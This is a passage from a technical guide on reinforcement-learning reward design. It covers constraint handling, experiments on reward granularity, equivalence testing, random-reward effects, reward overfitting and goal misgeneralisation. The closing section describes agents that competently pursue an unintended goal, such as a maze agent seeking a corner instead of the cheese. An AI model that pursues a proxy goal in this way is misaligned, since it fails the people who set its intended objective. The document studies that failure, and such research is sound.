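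Late tightening can therefore leave the agent with a policy that violates the constraint. Excess caution is easier to correct. If the wide sigmoid kept the agent further inside the boundary than necessary, narrowing it removes the cost there, and the agent can move back towards the boundary to earn more reward. It is safer to begin tightening while the agent still explores widely, and to hold each stage until the true violation rate stops falling.

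### Graded terminations on a walking robot

Constraints can also work through the return itself. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations", trained a four-legged robot by reducing all its future rewards whenever it violated a constraint. The reduction at each step is

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i\,\min\left(1, \frac{v_i}{v_i^{\max}}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the size of the violation of constraint $i$, $v_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violation, and $p_i$ is the maximum reduction. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by $1 - \delta$, as if the episode had ended with probability $\delta$. This only discourages violations if rewards are positive, since an agent with negative rewards would welcome an early end.

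The robot trained under more than 60 constraints, including limits on joint torques, impacts and posture. For constraints it must never violate, such as the one against hitting the ground with its knees, $p_i$ was 1. For the rest, $p_i$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Ten steps at the maximum violation leave 60 per cent of later rewards when $p_i$ is 0.05 and 6 per cent when it is 0.25. Dividing by the largest recent violation also tightens the constraint automatically, because smaller violations receive the full reduction as the worst ones shrink.

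The table gives results on flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs.

| Method | Total reward | Time with a joint over its torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all future reward | 0 | – |
| Graded terminations, $p_i = 1$ for every constraint | 0 | – |
| Penalty method with graded costs | 593 ± 50 | 8% ± 1% |
| Graded terminations, most $p_i$ rising from 0.05 to 0.25 | 683 ± 6 | 0.5% ± 0.3% |

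Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the binary version failed because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so every behaviour earns zero and the robot has no reward differences to learn from. But grading alone wasn't enough, since graded terminations also failed when they were too severe, as the second row shows. The researchers didn't test a binary version with a low maximum, such as losing 5 per cent of future reward for any violation. A robot trained that way might also have learned to walk, so the experiment shows that starting gently matters but leaves the effect of grading unclear.

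On the real robot, the trained policy succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts at stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body, and it exceeded a torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) later used the same terminations to train the robot from depth-camera images, and the robot cleared obstacles 1.5 times its own height.

Unlike a multiplier, this method has no budget, so the designer can't specify a violation rate. The agent will still accept a violation with $\delta = 0.1$ if it raises the rewards from that step on by more than about 11 per cent. The designer can only find out how often this happens by measuring it.

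### When the exact indicator is enough

An algorithm that uses score-function gradients doesn't need a smooth cost. The PPO version of Yu and colleagues' method weights each sampled action by

$$\hat{A}^{r} - \lambda\,\hat{A}^{c}$$

where $\hat{A}^r$ and $\hat{A}^c$ are the advantages computed from reward and from cost. The designer can therefore keep the exact indicator and smooth the multiplier instead.

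The policy's randomness smooths an indicator cost just as it smooths a step reward, and the gradient also shrinks when nearly every action violates the constraint. An exact indicator therefore works best when the starting policy is already safe some of the time.

Yu and colleagues also have a version based on SAC, an actor-critic algorithm whose actor follows the critics' slopes. An indicator is riskier there because it can make the cost critic flat, as described earlier for stepped rewards.

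The exact indicator can also be slow to learn from. Peng and colleagues used a smooth approximation of it to compute the policy's gradient, but updated the multiplier using the true share of safe episodes. At the 99.9 per cent level, their agent reached the required safety in about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than a version that used PPO to estimate the gradient. Smoothing let the faster version differentiate through a model of the cars' motion, whereas the PPO version first had to learn to predict costs, so the speed-up comes from the model as well as the smoothing.

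### Write the true constraint, train, then check

A designer can keep the real requirement separate from whatever makes training easier:

1. Write down the true constraint before choosing a cost. It should define a violation and state whether the limit applies to the number of violations, their total depth or the chance of having any in an episode.
2. Run the starting policy and record how often and how deeply it violates the constraint. If it is sometimes safe and the algorithm uses score-function gradients, train on the true cost first.
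3. If the policy almost always violates the constraint, use a cost that grows with depth, so that the agent can tell which way is safer. If violations are already rare but still too frequent, add a cost in a margin outside the danger zone.
4. If the algorithm differentiates the cost, use a sigmoid about as wide as the typical distance between the agent and the boundary. Narrow it in stages while the agent is still exploring.
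5. Update the multiplier from the true cost, even if the policy learns from a substitute. This keeps the pressure on until the agent meets the real limit. It doesn't guarantee the best return, because the agent may reduce the substitute cost in an inefficient way.
6. Freeze the final policy and measure violations by the definition in step 1. Test it as it will run in use, because turning off its random exploration can change how often it crosses the boundary. If cost was oscillating, test several late checkpoints too, since the last one may have come from a safe part of the cycle.

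Strict limits take many episodes to test. It takes about 3,000 independent episodes without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy's violation rate is below one in 1,000. Peng and colleagues simulated 4,096 trajectories per update. A policy with a rate of exactly one in 1,000 would fail in about four of them, give or take two, so a single batch can't reliably distinguish a policy that just meets the limit from one that just misses it.

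## Test whether granularity changed what the agent learned

Suppose two agents train on the same task, one with a smooth reward and one with a coarse version, and the smooth-reward agent performs better. The coarse reward may have favoured a different behaviour, or made the same behaviour harder to find. It may also have changed something unrelated to granularity, such as the size of the updates. An experiment can separate these explanations if the designer plans for it before training starts.

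### Change only the rounding

1. Pick one underlying quantity, such as a robot's speed or the share of tests a program passes, and record it in every run.
2. Make each reward by rounding that quantity. Round at the same point in every version, either at each step or once per episode, and write down the boundaries and the value of each level.
3. Work out on paper which behaviour each reward favours, and keep the prediction.
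4. Give every run the same starting weights, optimiser, batch size and number of updates. If one reward takes extra computation, compare at equal compute as well, since that reversed the result in Singh and colleagues' study of denser rewards.
5. Evaluate every agent on the unrounded quantity, using tasks that none of them trained on. Also score every agent on every version of the reward.
6. Record behaviour as well as score. Useful records include the spread of scores, the margin by which the agent clears each threshold, and a sample of its outputs.

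The pass-rate study on coding described earlier comes close to meeting these conditions because both of its rewards came from the same tests.

### What rounding changes by accident

Suppose the policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the designer replaces scores above the median with 1 and those below it with 0, the typical size of the advantage, measured by the standard deviation, rises from 0.29 to 0.50. Without normalisation, the run with coarse rewards therefore makes larger updates, and it may learn faster or become unstable for that reason alone.

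This increase comes from the values 0 and 1, not from the rounding. To see what the rounding itself removes, divide the range into $k$ equal bins and replace each score with the midpoint of its bin. The scores inside one bin have a variance of $1/(12k^2)$, which the rounding deletes. What remains is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_k) = \frac{1}{12}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k^2}\right)$$

| Bins | Share of variance kept | Correlation with the raw score |
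|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.97 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.99 |

Going from two levels to four recovers 19 points of variance, but going from four to eight recovers only 5. Comparing four levels with eight therefore means looking for a very small effect, unless the extra boundaries happen to separate behaviours that matter.

The position of a boundary can matter more than the number of boundaries. For a single cut at $t$, the squared correlation between the pass/fail result and the raw score is $3t(1-t)$, which is 75 per cent at the median, 27 per cent at $t = 0.9$ and 3 per cent at $t = 0.99$.

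These figures also change during training. If the agent improves until all its scores lie between 0.6 and 1, the reward with a cutoff at 0.5 is the same for every score and has zero variance. The designer should log the variance of both the raw score and the reward throughout each run, along with the share of groups in which all rewards are equal.

### Controls for the side effects

| Control | What the designer does | What it tests |
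|---|---|---|
| Matched variance | Rescales the coarse reward so that its spread on the starting policy equals the smooth reward's | Whether update size explains the gap |
| Retuned learning rate | Tries the same set of rates with each reward | Whether the settings suited one reward better |
| Moved thresholds | Keeps the number of levels but shifts the boundaries | Whether position matters more than number |
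| Shuffled levels | Deals each group's rewards out at random among its answers | Whether the model improves without any information from the reward |
| Late switch | Replaces the coarse reward with the smooth one late in training | Whether early training has a lasting effect |

In the example above, matching the variance means multiplying the 0-or-1 reward by 0.58. This leaves the best behaviour unchanged if reward is the only term in the objective. If the objective also includes a KL penalty, that penalty now counts about 1.7 times as much relative to the reward, so the designer should test the penalty strength too. This rescaling has no effect under GRPO, which already divides by the standard deviation, and little effect under optimisers such as Adam, which adjust for gradient size.

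Retuning can also introduce bias. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the best of several noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. If five learning rates are equally good and each average has a standard error of 0.5 points, the winner will look about 0.6 points better than it is. A designer who tries five rates for the smooth reward and one for the coarse reward would find a gap even if the two rewards worked equally well. Both rewards should get the same number of tuning trials, and the final comparison should use new seeds.

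Shuffling the rewards keeps their values, variance and number of ties, but breaks their link to behaviour. If shuffled rewards raise the score as much as real ones, the improvement doesn't depend on what the reward measures. This happens more often than you might expect, as the work on random rewards below illustrates.

*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful design for the late switch. It compares a sparse reward, a dense reward, and a switch in each direction. The dense reward added a potential based on closeness to the goal, intended to leave the best policies unchanged. The table gives the results for a simulated robot arm, with at least six runs per schedule.

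| Schedule | Performance |
|---|---|
| Sparse throughout | 0 |
| Dense throughout | 64 ± 13 |
| Sparse, then dense after 1/12 of training | 66 ± 11 |
| Sparse, then dense after 2/12 | 66 ± 17 |
| Sparse, then dense after 3/12 | 94 ± 4 |
| Dense, then sparse, at any of these times | 0 |

The 94 suggests that an early phase can have a lasting benefit even when it teaches the arm nothing measurable by itself. But only one of the three switching times produced this result, and picking the best of three has the same bias as picking the best learning rate. The zeros in the last row are also hard to interpret, because the switch came in the first quarter of training and the arm may have forgotten the task or may not have learned it yet. A score recorded at the moment of the switch would show which. Since these rewards differ in density, the results don't predict what a switch in granularity would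 do.

An algorithm that reuses old experience can keep learning partly from the old reward after the switch. This happens in the procedure that Park and colleagues describe, because it stores each reward as the agent received it. A designer can avoid this by recalculating the stored rewards.

### How to read a gap

A gap that closes with more training suggests that the slower run learned the same behaviour but took longer. The delay can still matter because compute costs money, so the useful measure is how much longer the slower run took to reach a given score.

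If the gap persists, scoring each agent on both rewards helps to explain it. Take the earlier choice between behaviour A, which always scores 0.6, and behaviour B, which scores 1.0 or 0.4 with equal chance. If training works perfectly, an agent trained on the raw score chooses B and one trained on a pass mark of 0.5 chooses A. Each agent then does better on its own reward, as expected when the two rewards have different optimal behaviours. Suppose instead that the pass-mark agent averaged 0.45 and passed 40 per cent of the time. B would be better on both measures, because it averages 0.70 and passes half the time, so training must have failed to find a better behaviour even under the pass mark. Vasan and colleagues' robot arm was a case of this kind, since agents trained on the guiding reward earned less of it than agents trained on another reward.

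As a further check, the designer can take the agent trained on the raw score and continue training it on the pass mark. If it moves from B to A, the pass mark favours A. If it stays at B and keeps outscoring the pass-mark agent on both rewards, the pass-mark agent failed to reach B in training.

The late switch tests whether early training has a lasting effect. After the switch, the agent should train on the smooth reward for at least as long as a fresh agent takes to level off. If it catches up, the coarse phase did no permanent harm. If it stays behind, the coarse phase had an effect that the smooth reward can't easily undo. The agent's actions may have become too uniform for it to explore, as in zero collapse, and adding noise back would test that.

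| Pattern | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The gap closes with more training | Slower path |
| The gap persists and each agent earns more of its own reward | Changed optimum |
| One agent earns more of both rewards, and the other catches up after the switch | Too little signal from the coarse reward |
| The gap remains long after the switch | Lasting effect of early training |
| Scores are equal but behaviour differs | Ties, or a measure that misses the difference |
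| No detected difference | Unclear without an equivalence test |

Two agents with the same average score can differ in a way that matters to users. If one always scores 0.7 and the other alternates between 0.4 and 1.0, only the first is dependable. Before attributing such a difference to the reward, the designer should check that it's larger than the difference between two agents trained on the same reward with different random seeds.

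### When to conclude that two rewards are equivalent

A non-significant difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, put the burden of proof the other way round. The designer first chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would affect a decision. The test then assumes that the two methods differ by at least $\delta$ and asks whether the data rule this out. At the 5 per cent level, they do so if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. (The interval is 90 per cent because the test allows a 5 per cent error on each side.)

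In an invented example, a smooth grader costs more to run than a coarse one, and the designer would pay for it only if it raised the final score by at least 0.75 points. The designer trains ten pairs of agents, using the same random seed within each pair, and scores them all on the same fine-grained measure.

| Seed | Smooth | Coarse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 70.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 69.6 | 70.0 | −0.4 |
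| 3 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 70.2 | 70.9 | −0.7 |
| 6 | 69.7 | 69.4 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 70.5 | 70.7 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 69.9 | 69.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 0.1 |

The mean difference is 0.30 and the standard deviation of the differences, $s_D$, is 0.59. With ten pairs, the 90 per cent interval is

$$0.30 \pm 1.83 \times \frac{0.59}{\sqrt{10}} = 0.30 \pm 0.34$$

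This interval runs from −0.04 to 0.64, inside the margin, so the designer can treat the rewards as equivalent for this purpose. The result would be undecided with a margin of 0.5. With only the first three pairs, the interval would run from −0.78 to 1.51 and rule out very little. However, a standard test finds no significant difference with either three pairs or ten.

The result here depends on pairing. If the designer ignored the pairs and compared two independent groups, the interval would run from −0.21 to 0.81, which includes zero. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends pairing for this reason. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out that pairing helps only when two runs with the same seed tend to do well or badly together. In the invented data, the correlation between paired runs is 0.59. In real training, this correlation can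 weaken once the runs' rewards lead to different updates, so the designer should check it.

Knopov and Shvai also give a formula for the number of runs. Adapted to pairs, for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero, it becomes

$$n \ge \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, s_D^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{8.6\, s_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

This gives 6 pairs for the example, or 8 after correcting for small samples. Without pairing, the same aim would take about 14 runs per reward. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

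It is easy to underestimate how many runs are needed. Knopov and Shvai revisit an earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model, which had two runs per method and an equivalence margin of 0.01. The average scores differed by less than 0.006, but the test couldn't show equivalence. By their calculation, it had about a 3 per cent chance of doing so, and even identical methods would have needed 12 runs each. That number is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 4 to 3,542, because the variance was estimated from four runs. They suggest planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variance, and they don't trust the formula below five runs.

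Resampling doesn't solve the problem of small samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the observed differences to estimate an interval. But *Position* (2024), a study of reinforcement learning benchmarks, finds that bootstrap intervals fail often with few seeds, so it calls for at least 100 per algorithm and environment. The interval in the worked example avoids the bootstrap but assumes that the differences are roughly normal. If one run in ten collapses to zero, that assumption fails and the average describes none of the runs well. In that case, it makes more sense to report how often each reward leads to collapse and to show every run separately. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* considers five runs almost always too few for strong claims, and even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed.

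### A pass/fail measure can make gradual change look sudden

The protocol calls for a fine-grained measure because a coarse one can distort the comparison. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that when abilities seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew, the abruptness could come from the researcher's choice of metric, with the models' outputs held fixed. Quanta Magazine describes one of the paper's cases, addition, where larger models got steadily more of the digits right.

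If a model gets each of ten digits right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 11 to 35 per cent. Scoring only whole answers can therefore distort a comparison of rewards. Two agents with digit accuracies of 0.4 and 0.5 would both score about zero, while agents at 0.8 and 0.9 would seem far apart.

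Later work showed that the metric doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks during training, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three began to improve when training loss fell below a certain point, although the last two are continuous.

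*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that on tasks such as addition, runs that differed only in their seed fell into two clusters, one successful and one not. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous error based on the worst token in each answer. The evidence is mixed, however. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a reanalysis of thousands of models on twelve benchmarks, none of which showed a sharp transition.

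The designer of a granularity experiment therefore needs both a continuous measure and a separate curve for each seed. The separate curves show whether a coarse reward slowed all the runs or prevented some of them from learning.

### Some models improve under random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths language model, with a reward that was 0 or 1 at random. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set rose by 21.4 points from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

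On this model and benchmark, less than 8 points of the gain therefore depended on the reward being correct. Two rewards of different granularity could produce nearly equal gains even if the model learned little from either, and a designer could wrongly conclude that granularity doesn't matter.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without code. After training with random rewards, more than 90 per cent of answers contained code. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

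It's less clear why random rewards would strengthen this habit, since they give every answer an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues suggest the cause is clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This could favour what the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, the gain didn't reliably appear, and results varied a lot between seeds.

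Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal, and they report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models as well. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm.

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each one, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorised answers.

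The starting score may have been too low as well. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that prompt format substantially affects the untrained model, so some of the gain may come from learning to handle the test format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results, and they argue that understated baselines inflated the gains.

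The effect also occurs outside Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised the score of a version of OLMo-2 from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. Its training prompts contained only random tokens and an instruction to solve a maths problem. Removing the instruction changed the outcome sharply. A designer therefore can't rule out the effect from the model's family and has to test the particular model.

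*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the cause is still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. Whatever the cause, the same precautions apply. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random rewards as a control and testing several model families. For granularity, shuffled levels serve as that control. It also helps to find the best prompt for the untrained model first, and to test on problems written after the model's training data. On AIME 2025, a competition written after that data, Shao and colleagues' weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

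### A reward can suit only one algorithm

Designers often tune a smooth reward until their algorithm learns well from it. If they then round the reward and see worse results, the rounding may have undone that tuning.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calls a reward function overfitted if it beats an alternative with one algorithm and its settings but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings. The paper tests for this in a small grid world where an agent must drink before it can eat. True performance was the number of time steps the agent spent not hungry. Each reward function assigned one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

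They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the true measure. The rankings with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.99 had a rank correlation of 0.07, so they agreed on roughly 54 per cent of pairs, barely better than chance. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. For 107 hand-written functions, the correlations between different algorithms' rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

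Noise probably lowers these correlations, because each score is an average over ten agents and noise can change the order of reward functions that are about equally good. Changing the discount factor probably lowers them too, because it can change which behaviour a given reward favours. Part of that result may therefore come from a changed optimum instead of a difference in learning.

Picking extreme results exaggerates a difference. In the most striking case, one reward function scored 232,055 with DDQN, a variant of DQN, and 107 with another algorithm, A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still significant but had shrunk by almost half.

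They also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to design a reward for this task. Only 47 per cent wrote a function that favoured the right behaviour in every layout. Of the 22 who had tried several functions and whose function worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted, which the study defined as an earlier attempt clearly beating the final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. Trying more functions makes this definition easier to meet, so the 68 per cent is a rough figure.

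All of this comes from one grid world, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. The designer can easily check the risk by repeating the comparison with a second algorithm and a second discount factor, retuning each time. If the coarse reward loses under one algorithm and wins under the other, the results reflect how well each reward fits the algorithm and don't support a general ranking of the two rewards.

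### What trained behaviour reveals about goals

Different goals can lead to the same actions in training, so an agent's behaviour there can't establish what it wants. Such behaviour can't show, for example, that a pass mark produced an agent that cares only about passing.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". They prove that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, a policy that pursues the corner can come as close to the best training score as real training does. That policy would then ignore the cheese in new mazes where it isn't in the corner. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent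 competently pursues the wrong goal.

Granularity affects how strongly training penalises such a policy. Suppose that in 2 per cent of mazes the cheese is a tenth of the maze's width away from the corner. With a reward of 1 only for reaching the cheese, the corner-seeker loses 0.02 on average. With a smooth reward for ending close to the cheese, it loses 0.002, and with a pass mark that accepts anything within a fifth of the width, it loses nothing. The strict binary reward separates the two goals best here, so a finer reward doesn't necessarily teach the intended goal more reliably.

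To learn more about the agent's goal, the designer has to test the agent where the candidate goals lead to different actions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of one shape and colour, and most then trained on another object. Brown and Young then placed every agent in new mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

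The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Giving each object a single score was enough to predict which object an agent would choose more often in 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting, although the agents had never had to choose between two goals during training. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences.

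An agent that switches late from a coarse reward to a smooth one may match the other agents on the training task but still choose differently elsewhere, so the designer should repeat the comparison in new situations. Brown and Young found that the order of training can have lasting effects, but they used the same reward scheme throughout, so their results don't show that granularity has such effects.

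This kind of test can show that agents trained on a coarse reward chose one object over another more often than agents trained on a smooth reward. It can't identify a single goal, because many goals would produce the same choices in the mazes tested. An agent's failure to reach an object can also look like a preference when the agent just can't find its way there. Trials with each object alone would reveal this inability and should come first.
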